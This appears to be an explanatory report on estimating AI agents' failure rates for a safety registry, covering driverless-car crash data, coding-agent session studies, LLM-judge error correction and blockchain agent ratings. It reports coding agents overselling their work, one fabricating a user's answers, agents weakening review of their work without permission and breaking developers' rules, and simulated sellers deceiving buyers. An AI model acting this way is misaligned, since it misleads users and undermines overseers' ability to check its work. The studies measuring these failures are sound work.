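Austin has the highest crash rate of the four cities, but its combined estimate is almost the same as San Francisco's and Los Angeles's. The weights on the cities' own rates are surprisingly low for cities with so many crashes. If rates within a city varied only by chance, all four weights would be about 0.9 or higher. Jang found much larger variation within cities across software versions and three-month periods, which lowers the weights.

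Some of that variation may not be real. One version accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and in the full model it crashes about 14 times as often per mile as its predecessor. Waymo is unlikely to have released such a bad update everywhere. More likely, the model assigns the wrong number of miles to each version, because the published mileage is broken down only by city.

### Predicting crashes in a new city

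The model's prediction for a new city relies most on the existing cities similar to it, and is less certain if none are similar. To measure similarity, Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small hexagons and described each by its roads, population, land use and past crashes. A neural network learned to place hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging over each city's hexagons then gave every pair of cities a similarity score of up to 1.

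| New city | Most similar city (score) | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Rough prediction with the version effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

All three predictions are well below 2.90, the lowest rate among the existing cities. This is apparently because the paper's formula for new cities leaves out the version effect, which multiplies the crash rate by about six for the version that makes up most of the record. Including the version effect gives the rough figures in the last column, which are within the range of the existing cities.

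Even without this problem, the predictions would be too uncertain for an insurer to set a price. The upper limit for Miami is about 250 times the lower limit. An insurer would also need to predict claims rather than crashes. Jang cites an earlier study that found about 0.43 liability claims per million Waymo miles, less than a tenth of the rate of reported crashes.

Jang tested the model by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Allowing cities to have different rates worked far better than giving them all the same rate. But the similarity scores did not help, since a model that treated the cities as exchangeable predicted the hidden ones at least as well. In Jang's simulations, even if the learned scores really were better than a simpler measure of similarity, it would take about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing it.

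An insurer covering an agent at a new company has the same difficulty. It can learn from the agent's record at other companies, but it needs records from many of them to find out which similarities between companies matter.

### When operators don't publish their mileage

Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that different vehicles have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this for every operator that files federal reports, including those that publish no mileage. A language model read the operators' descriptions and sorted the crashes into the categories that federal researchers use for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang then compared each type's share of 828 self-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024, mainly the driverless ones, with its share of human drivers' crashes.

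Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition of a reportable crash. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

These results don't show that driverless cars are safer. Suppose fleet P has 0.2 turning crashes and 1.8 other crashes per million miles, while fleet Q has 1 turning crash and 9 others. Turning crashes make up 10% of the total for both, but Q crashes five times as often. A fleet can also have a low share of one crash type because it has many crashes of other types.

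A related method, quasi-induced exposure, estimates how much each group drives from how often other vehicles hit its cars. In rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front about as often as they are hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. This lower ratio would be good evidence of careful driving if being hit depended only on time on the road, but a car that brakes abruptly may cause others to hit it, which would also lower its ratio. Jang found no sign of this in the rear-end crashes, though the data can't rule it out.

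The federal reports can mislead in other ways. Waymo records "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. An analyst who selected only "none" would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because companies collect cars that can't continue by themselves even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted a crash as serious if any vehicle was towed, the share of reversing crashes was ten times that among human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were serious.

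The operators also write the crash descriptions, and this affected the language model's judgments. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. The model reached the same conclusion in only seven of them, although its instructions were to ignore fault and consider only the contact. A registry that uses a language model to grade agents' failures should therefore give it the original logs instead of the operator's account.

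## Records of coding and interviewing agents in use

Unlike crash reports, which cover only failures, logs of coding sessions record the work whether or not anything went wrong, so researchers with enough logs can count both failures and exposure. They still have to decide which sessions contain a failure, and there are usually too many logs for people to read them all.

### Overselling and weakened review in 8,600 sessions

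*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. Most came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

The judge looked for two kinds of failure. One was overselling, where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better checked than the log showed. The other was weakening the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. A failure counted even if the agent later corrected it, and was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case of overselling, a faulty tool returned blank answers to all sixteen questions an agent had asked its user. The agent made up the answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

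Claude Fable drafted the judging rules, and the researchers revised them after checking results from 100 random sessions. Claude Opus 5 then judged every session, and GPT-5.6 Sol argued against each severe finding and could overturn it. If the severity was unclear from the log, the judge had to treat the case as not severe. These precautions reduce false alarms but probably cause some severe cases to be missed.

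| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| All overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe weakening of review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| All weakening of review | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Sessions judged for weakening of review | 4,990 | 3,671 |

Counting only severe cases cuts the overselling rate in SWE-chat by a factor of 19. The rate also depends on the source of the sessions, since the same judge found six times as much overselling in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions.

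Many sessions had no review for the agent to weaken, so they counted toward the exposure even though the agent had no chance to fail in this way. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of weakened review, almost half the total. Transluce suggests that this user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Without those 41 cases, the severe rate would be about 1.1%.

Transluce also gave rates for six Claude models in SWE-chat, counting severe and lesser cases together.

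| Model | Overselling | Sessions | Weakened review | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 17.4% | 46 | 12.5% | 48 |
| Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 166 | 6.0% | 168 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.5% | 3,741 | 16.0% | 3,928 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.6% | 487 | 11.5% | 495 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 101 | 10.7% | 103 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 62.2% | 37 | 25.0% | 36 |

Opus 4.7 did best on overselling but fourth best on weakened review. Its record is short, and the Wilson interval for its overselling rate runs from 9% to 31%. Even so, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

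The bigger problem is that sessions were not randomly assigned to models, which did different work for different people. Transluce warns that this makes comparisons between models unreliable. A single user could change the order. The 41 severe cases would make up 8.3 percentage points of Sonnet 4.6's 11.5% rate if they had all come from that model, but only 1 point of Opus 4.6's 16.0% if they had all come from Opus. Transluce recommends replaying the same tasks with each agent.

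### Failures that developers complained about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They counted a failure only when the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. A language model found 29,896 possible failures, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the logs supported. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

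| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran commands or tools incorrectly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a failure could have more than one type. About 90.5% of failures led only to extra work or lost trust for the developer, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 failures did damage that was hard to reverse. Severity was the hardest thing to judge, and the language model's label matched the experts' final label just 64% of the time.

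Tang and colleagues did not compare models. Most of their data did not record the model, and Claude models produced 94.9% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat. The agent was also unknown in 44% of sessions. The rest included 6,648 sessions with Claude Code but only 39 with Gemini CLI.

Broken rules made up 49% of failures among agents that developers run from a command line and 32% among agents in code editors. The figures imply about 34 such failures per 100 command-line sessions and 28 per 100 editor sessions. But command-line sessions are longer, so the order reverses per 100 developer messages, with about 2.5 failures at the command line and 4.3 in editors. Which setting looks safer therefore depends on whether failures are counted per session or per message. The two settings also involved different agents and tasks, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the setting.

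Failures also clustered within projects. A session that followed a failed session in the same project had a failure 52% of the time, compared with 34% for a session that followed one without a failure. An interval calculated as if sessions were independent will therefore be too narrow.

### Why the two studies cannot make one ranking

The studies by Transluce and by Tang and colleagues both used SWE-chat, so combining their totals would count some sessions twice. They also define failures differently, since Transluce could count an exaggerated claim that the user never noticed, while Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer objected. Transluce found overselling in 35% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues' figures imply that developers objected to a misreport in at most 18% of command-line sessions.

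Counting objections favours agents whose users don't check their work. It also misses mistakes that developers fix without objecting, which Tang and colleagues think happens more often with small coding errors than with broken rules.

Even with more careful definitions, the agents' records would still come from different tasks. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page, exactly one system answered each prompt, so the data contain no direct comparison of two agents on the same request.

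### Where the risky actions are

Even a sound ranking of coding agents would leave out much of the most dangerous work that agents do. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, Claude scored 998,481 calls for risk on a scale from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Claude then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

| Kind of action | Average risk score |
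|---|---|
| Checking whether computer systems are working | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 |

Most actions were low-risk, but Anthropic warns that its averages can hide unusually risky deployments. The 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible could be spread across every deployment or concentrated in a few. If they all came from deployments that accounted for 2% of actions, 40% of those deployments' actions would appear irreversible. An insurer covering one of those deployments would learn little about its risk from the overall average.

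About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, so a registry that relies on users to report failures may miss more of them on complex tasks. Anthropic thinks its method overstates human involvement.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A registry that counted interruptions as failures would penalise agents with experienced users.

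The scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring harm. Claude could not distinguish real actions from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were tests. The analysis also left out kinds of action with too few customers, which could include some of the most unusual risks.

### When most flags are false

All three studies used language models to read logs. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false flags. For example, if 1% of 10,000 sessions contain a failure, a model that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions would flag 80 sessions with failures and 99 without.

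| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions with a failure | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 clean sessions | 99 | 9,801 |

Of the 179 flags, 99 are false, or about 55%. The flag rate is 1.79%, almost twice the true failure rate.

If p is the true failure rate, t is the share of failures the judge catches, and f is the share of clean sessions it wrongly flags, then

flag rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

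Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flag rate − f)/(t − f)

Here that is (1.79% − 1%)/(80% − 1%), which gives 1%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and was published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this version for failure rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

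Correcting for a classifier's errors sometimes barely changes the estimated rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-on skills for agents, and the classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a check of 200 skills, it caught 82.5% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. The corrected rate was 26.5%, because the misses and false flags almost cancelled out. If only 1% of skills had been flawed, the same classifier would have flagged about 6.6%, and 87% of those flags would have been false.

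A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of records, but according to the paper, that result is uninformative about the true defect rate. If a perfect judge flagged none of 300 sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%. If the judge caught only one failure in five and raised no false flags, the bound would be about 5%.

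### How false flags can reverse an order

Suppose that D's true failure rate is 1.5% and E's is 2.0%, and that the judge catches 80% of both agents' failures. It wrongly flags 1% of E's clean sessions but 2% of D's, perhaps because D's company often approves exceptions that look like broken rules. The flag rates are

D: 1.5% × 80% + 98.5% × 2% = 3.2%

E: 2.0% × 80% + 98.0% × 1% = 2.6%

D now looks worse than E. A difference in false flags of just over 0.4 percentage points would be enough to reverse their order.

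Correcting both agents with the average false-flag rate of 1.5% would give 2.1% for D and 1.4% for E, which is still the wrong order, so each agent needs its own correction. But people would have to check about 11,600 clean sessions per agent to reliably detect a difference between false-flag rates of 1.0% and 1.4%, and D has only 600 sessions in total.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found a similar distortion in a comparison of prompts. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer checked the answers for unsupported claims. The scorer did well overall (an F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but its false-flag rate ranged from 1 in 38 after one prompt to 7 in 21 after another. These samples are small, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

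A larger check used the same 300 pairs of model and question for each prompt. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing certainty produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. By the labels of a second language model, used as the reference, the difference was 2.3 points, which chance could explain. The result therefore depended on the judge, but the reference model can make mistakes too, so the check doesn't establish which judge was right.

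For another pair of prompts, Crayton corrected each prompt's results separately. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The correction was too uncertain to be useful because it relied on only 48 checked responses per prompt.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting one agent's scores with a judge's error rates measured on another agent can make the estimates worse. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that performs at chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by t − f, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for two models ranked them in the wrong order with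 apparent confidence.

For rare failures, it may be easier to have people check every flag. At the rates above, they would check about 19 sessions for D and 155 for E. Removing the false flags would leave confirmed failure rates of 1.2% and 1.6%, in the right order. Both rates are too low because the judge misses some failures, and the order is reliable only if it misses a similar share for both agents. If it caught 80% of D's failures but only half of E's, the confirmed rates would be 1.2% and 1.0%, in the wrong order.

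People would therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged sessions from each agent. The sample would have to be large, since very few of those sessions contain a failure. Inserting invented failures into copies of the logs and counting how many the judge catches would take less work, but real failures may be harder to spot than invented ones.

### Two reviewers of an interviewing agent

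Human reviewers can disagree enough to hide months of improvement in an agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, checking nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. Zhang and Esposito combined these aspects into an index.

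Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on recordings from the same batches. The agent improved by only 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

The simple average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the increase was 0.102 a month. On 10 August, for example, reviewer B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%), which lowered the batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations even though the agent had not become any worse.

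They could make this adjustment because the reviewers overlapped. Their model is

score = agent's level in that batch + reviewer's severity + chance

If A's average is 0.5 and B's is −0.3 in the same batch, a change in the agent over time cannot explain the gap. Nine shared batches gave nine estimates of the gap, and A's scores linked the earlier batches to the later ones. If B had replaced A in May without overlap, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

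The method assumes that neither reviewer gets harder recordings and that the gap stays constant. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would explain, so the adjustment is less reliable for a single batch than for the trend. Reviewer A's scores alone also improved, by 0.124 a month. But if both reviewers had become more lenient at the same rate, that would look like improvement too.

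A single severity correction for each reviewer is not enough. Reviewer B was much stricter than reviewer A about delays but about equally strict about frozen video, which leaves less room for judgement. B was more lenient about critical failures, such as a dropped session, and its rate of flagging them was 2.2 percentage points lower in the same batches. An agent reviewed only by B could therefore look worse on the index but better on critical failures than if only A had reviewed it.

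A registry comparing several agents should have some reviewers score every agent, and have two reviewers score the same part of each batch. This also applies to AI judges, so if the registry updates its judge, it should run the old and new versions on some of the same logs.

### How quickly a record goes stale

A corrected record still describes the agent at the time of the review. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly the interviewing agent's level changed between known updates. Their model adds uncertainty for every week without a new review:

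variance after h weeks = P + q × h

P is the variance just after the last review, about 0.003, and q is the variance added each week. The estimated weekly standard deviation was 0.086, so q is about 0.0074.

The largest change around a known update was 0.20 standard deviations. Uncertainty reaches that size when

h = (0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

After about five weeks, the company could no longer rule out a change as large as its biggest update.

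The five-week figure is very imprecise, with a range from 1 to 21 weeks. Fourteen batches are too few to estimate the rate of change well, and the agent seems to have changed in a few jumps instead of drifting steadily. One large jump came in late May, and no logged update explains it. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump separately, the estimated drift between the remaining batches fell to zero. Possible causes of the jump include an unlogged change, an unannounced update by the model's supplier and a different mix of candidates.

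The five-week limit therefore does not apply to every agent's record. Old evidence may stay reliable for longer if the operator controls every change to its agent, and for less time if a supplier often changes the model.

Old observations can still be useful if they get less weight. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the right weight depends on both the age of a review and its size. With their drift rate and variation between interviews, three equally large reviews would get roughly these weights in an estimate of the agent's current level:

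| Recordings per review | Now | 4 weeks ago | 8 weeks ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 10 | 49% | 30% | 22% |

Older recordings add little when there are 300 new ones, but they are worth keeping when there are only ten, because chance is then a bigger problem than drift.

A registry can do something similar with failure counts. Suppose D had 3 failures in its latest 200 sessions and 6 in 400 sessions ten weeks earlier. If the registry halves the weight of a session every five weeks, the older record counts as 1.5 failures in 100 sessions. D's observed rate is still 1.5%, but it is now based on the equivalent of 300 sessions instead of 600. In the earlier shrinkage example, the weight on D's own record would fall from 86% to 75%.

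The registry should test which rate of discounting best predicts later failures and use that rate. Gradual discounting suits slow drift better than sudden changes. After a major update, the registry should start a new record and use the old one only as a prior.

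## Ratings left by users and by other agents

Most operators keep their agents' logs private, so a buyer may have to rely on public ratings from an agent's earlier customers, some of which may be agents themselves. The best-studied system for such ratings is *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard for listing and rating agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. The standard went live in January 2026 and defines separate registries for agents' identities, their ratings, and independent checks of their work.

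Anyone can register an agent by paying only a transaction fee, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it, even without having used it. A rating is a number with optional labels that the reviewer makes up, such as "uptime" or "quality". An early draft of the standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer, but the live version has neither rule. There is no official overall score. Software that reads the registry chooses which reviewers and labels to include and gets back a simple average.

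### What the ratings contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
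| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Average ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who showed signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations did not link to a description. The number of registrations has kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 across blockchain-based markets by October, but that count also includes any placeholders.

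Even if every rating were honest, the average rated agent would have a shorter record than agent B's ten sessions. The scores also measure different things. Some reviewers used them to report an agent's revenue in dollars, and others to give yes-or-no answers. The label "review" had a median score of 4 on Ethereum, but a quarter of its scores were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with a perfect 5 out of 5 would therefore rank below one with 40 out of 100. Few of the common labels had much to do with rule-breaking or harm.

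Reviewers may have used an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of payment that agents usually accept, and the remaining reviewers left 94.9% of the ratings.

Reviewers were counted as a possible coordinated group if the same account had first sent them money. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people could receive their first funds from the same account. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

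Agents seem to have left few of these ratings. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that most feedback came from ordinary accounts and that agents rarely interacted with each other.

### Why better statistics cannot rescue the ratings

Shrinkage and funnel plots account for chance, but they assume that the reports are a fair sample of what an agent did. False or selective reports violate that assumption.

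Suppose that someone adds 300 invented clean sessions to agent B's record of one failure in ten. With the Beta(2, 98) prior used earlier, B's estimated failure rate becomes

(1 + 2)/(310 + 100) = 0.7%

The false reports move B from last place to first. They also narrow its 95% credible interval from 0.6–6.5% to 0.2–1.8%, which makes the estimate look more certain. On a funnel plot centred on 2%, B would fall below the lower limit and appear unusually safe.

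Honest reports can mislead in the same way if customers are more likely to report failures than clean sessions. If D's customers reported all 9 failures but only one in ten of the 591 clean sessions, D would have 9 failures in about 68 reports, or 13%. D would look dangerous because the upper funnel limit for 68 reports is about 5.3%.

A registry could correct for this if it knew how false and missing reports affected each agent's score, but the effect varies. Xiong and colleagues removed suspect ratings and looked at the agents that still had some ratings left. For these agents, the suspect ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. People can measure an honest judge's mistakes by checking a sample of logs, but these reports often have no log to check.

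Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median and limiting each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a limit would bring that reviewer's influence closer to that of a single rating. A median also changes little when a minority of ratings are false. But suspect reviewers left 96% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base, so the median there would mostly reflect their scores.

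### Discarded identities

A bad record is useful only if it stays attached to the agent. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of sessions, and its operator registers it as a new agent after every failure. On average, the agent needs only about 25 sessions to produce 12 clean ones in a row, which is agent A's entire record. A run of 100 clean sessions would take about 376,000.

A buyer learns less from an agent's clean record if operators can discard a bad record by registering again. Suppose that half of new agents fail in 2% of sessions and half in 10%. If nobody can register again, 12 clean sessions lower the probability that an agent is in the worse half from 50% to 26%. If every operator keeps registering again until it has 12 clean sessions, the probability stays at 50%, because both kinds of agent end up with the same record.

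Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of every newcomer, including the honest ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this as a social harm inherent in identities that are easy to create, since newcomers have to "pay their dues" before anyone trusts them. A may be as safe as it looks, but buyers have reason to distrust it because other operators have discarded their records.

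### When a good reputation tempts an agent to cheat

A long record is harder to fake, but it may also give an agent more to gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can work honestly or take its customers' money and start again. The agent's reputation consists of how good its ratings are and how much evidence supports them, and both bring in more business.

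In each period, an honest agent earns a fee on the business it handles and pays for the quality of its work. A cheating agent takes a larger share of that business once, pays a fixed cost to restart, and loses most or all of its reputation. If reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive when

share it can take > fee/(1 − β)

Here β is the value today of one dollar earned next period, so the right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on a steady amount of business. In the paper's main example, the fee is 6% and a cheat can take 70%. With β at 0.9, the fees are worth 60% of one period's business, less than the 70% from cheating. With β at 0.95, they are worth 120%, and a better reputation makes the agent more honest.

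Under the paper's formula, with β at 0.9 and a restart cost of 5% of the maximum business per period, the agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45% of the maximum, and then cheats. A deposit of about 8% of the business it handles would remove the incentive to cheat, if locking up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period. These figures apply to the limiting case in which a restarted agent regains almost no business. Cheating would be more attractive if it could recover quickly.

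How much reputation an agent keeps after misconduct also matters. In a comparison by Gatta and colleagues, some agents had to start again, while others kept their identity and saw their ratings fall only gradually. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations for agents that had to start again, because they lost more future business. A registry should therefore make proven misconduct count heavily at once, instead of averaging it into years of good ratings.

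In the model, deposits make business less profitable for honest agents, which then put less effort into quality. A deposit large enough to stop theft could therefore lead to more careless mistakes.

Gatta and colleagues used theory and numerical solutions, with no market data. Some real evidence comes from eBay, where sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site, according to earlier research cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Some sellers may have cheated because they planned to leave, but others may have left because their service had worsened. The model from Gatta and colleagues also covers only deliberate cheating. An agent that misunderstands a refund policy will make the same mistakes whatever its reputation is worth, unless the incentive leads its operator to fix the problem.

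### What the proposed remedies do for newcomers

| Remedy | What an agent with no history gets | Whom it may exclude | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of payment or interaction | Nothing until its first job | Free services, and customers without accepted proof | None of the proposed rule |
| Deposits | A way to back its promises | Operators with little money | Theory and experimental markets |
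| Entry fee and capped payments | A small amount of initial trust | Agents with few links to others | Real network data, simulated attacks |
| Independent validation | Evidence before its first customer | Operators who cannot afford the checks | None on a live ERC-8004 registry |
| A buyer's own payment network | No rating | New buyers and new providers | Real payments, simulated attacks |

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This would remove almost all the existing ratings, which is reasonable given how little they reveal. Payment records would also show how often customers used the agent, which ratings don't. But a payment doesn't show that the work went well or what happened to customers who paid and left no rating, and two accounts with the same owner can pay each other.

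Deposits can help an agent with no record because a customer can rely on the money at stake. Lei and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. Sellers knew the quality of their goods and could lie about it. With ratings alone, they exploited the system. In the other version, sellers could attach a deposit to a claim, and a buyer who proved the claim false received the deposit minus a fixed fee. Deception fell, as it had in an earlier experiment with human buyers and AI sellers.

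The simulation made disputes easy because buyers always learned the true quality after paying. In practice, a customer may never find out that an agent leaked private data, and someone has to decide whether a refund broke the rules. ERC-8004 requires no deposit. A contributor to the forum discussion *ERC-8004* argued that one fixed design would not suit the range of work agents do. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes penalties that follow an agent's identity across blockchains, but an operator might still escape them by creating a new identity.

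AgentValve charges newcomers a nonrefundable fee. A new provider that pays $5 receives $5 of initial trust, which limits how much buyers can risk on it at first. Satisfied customers add to that trust, and complaints use it up. At any moment, honest participants can lose no more than the total trust they have extended to dishonest ones, however many identities the dishonest ones create.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions. Adding 10,000 false identities did not increase the possible loss. But 44 of 100 sampled payments were impossible because the network had too little trust between the two sides, and even the loosest limits tested allowed only 50 of the 100. Nearly all payments went through on larger, denser artificial networks. The cap applies to losses at any one time, not to the total over a year. If a buyer fails to report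 a problem before the deadline, the provider gets its trust back and can cause another loss.

Independent validation helps a newcomer most directly, because a validator can test an agent that has never had a customer. ERC-8004's third registry would record such checks, including those where a validator repeats the agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no live version of the registry on the three blockchains by May, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out for lack of meaningful data. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes five kinds of security check and a common risk score from 0 to 100.

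In the early draft of ERC-8004, an agent's owner chose both the validator and the work it checked, so the owner could submit only the agent's best work. A registry could avoid this by choosing the tasks itself. Price is another obstacle, since a check that costs at least $1 makes no sense for a typical one-cent job. Testing the agent once per version, on tasks like the buyer's, would spread the cost over many jobs.

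### Ratings from a buyer's own payment network

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses past payments instead of ratings. The system starts with the providers a buyer already pays, finds other customers of those providers, and looks at whom else those customers pay. The total paid at each link in this chain limits how much trust can pass through it. If a buyer has paid a known provider $4, and another customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, the simplest version gives the new provider a score of 4. Fake customers can raise a score only by spending real money at providers the buyer already uses.

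The data covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in total, made between March and August 2026. Ramji and colleagues ranked providers for 813 buyers, then checked which new provider each buyer paid next.

| Method | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Simulated cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 |
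| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices about as well as a simple count of shared customers, so its advantage is that manipulating it with false accounts costs much more. The $8,259 cost under Anduin is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Misleading the single largest buyer would cost only $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. Reaching the top ten in a count of all customers would cost $848, even though that method looks the hardest to manipulate.

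The test provides little evidence about safety because it measured whom buyers paid next, and buyers may keep paying an agent whose failures they haven't noticed. The 813 buyers in the test were a small, active minority of 136,646, most of whom made no payment in the following month. The security proof applies only if no honest customer has paid the dishonest provider, so it does not cover an agent that works honestly for a year and then cheats.

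A new provider gets no score until someone else tries it, and a new buyer gets no recommendations. The first customers must still take a risk, but they can limit it without trusting any record. If a buyer lets a new agent approve one refund of up to $10 per session, mistaken refunds in its first 100 sessions cannot cost more than $1,000. The buyer can raise the limit as it logs more sessions. If Gatta and colleagues are right that larger sums can increase the temptation to cheat, any deposit should rise with the limit.
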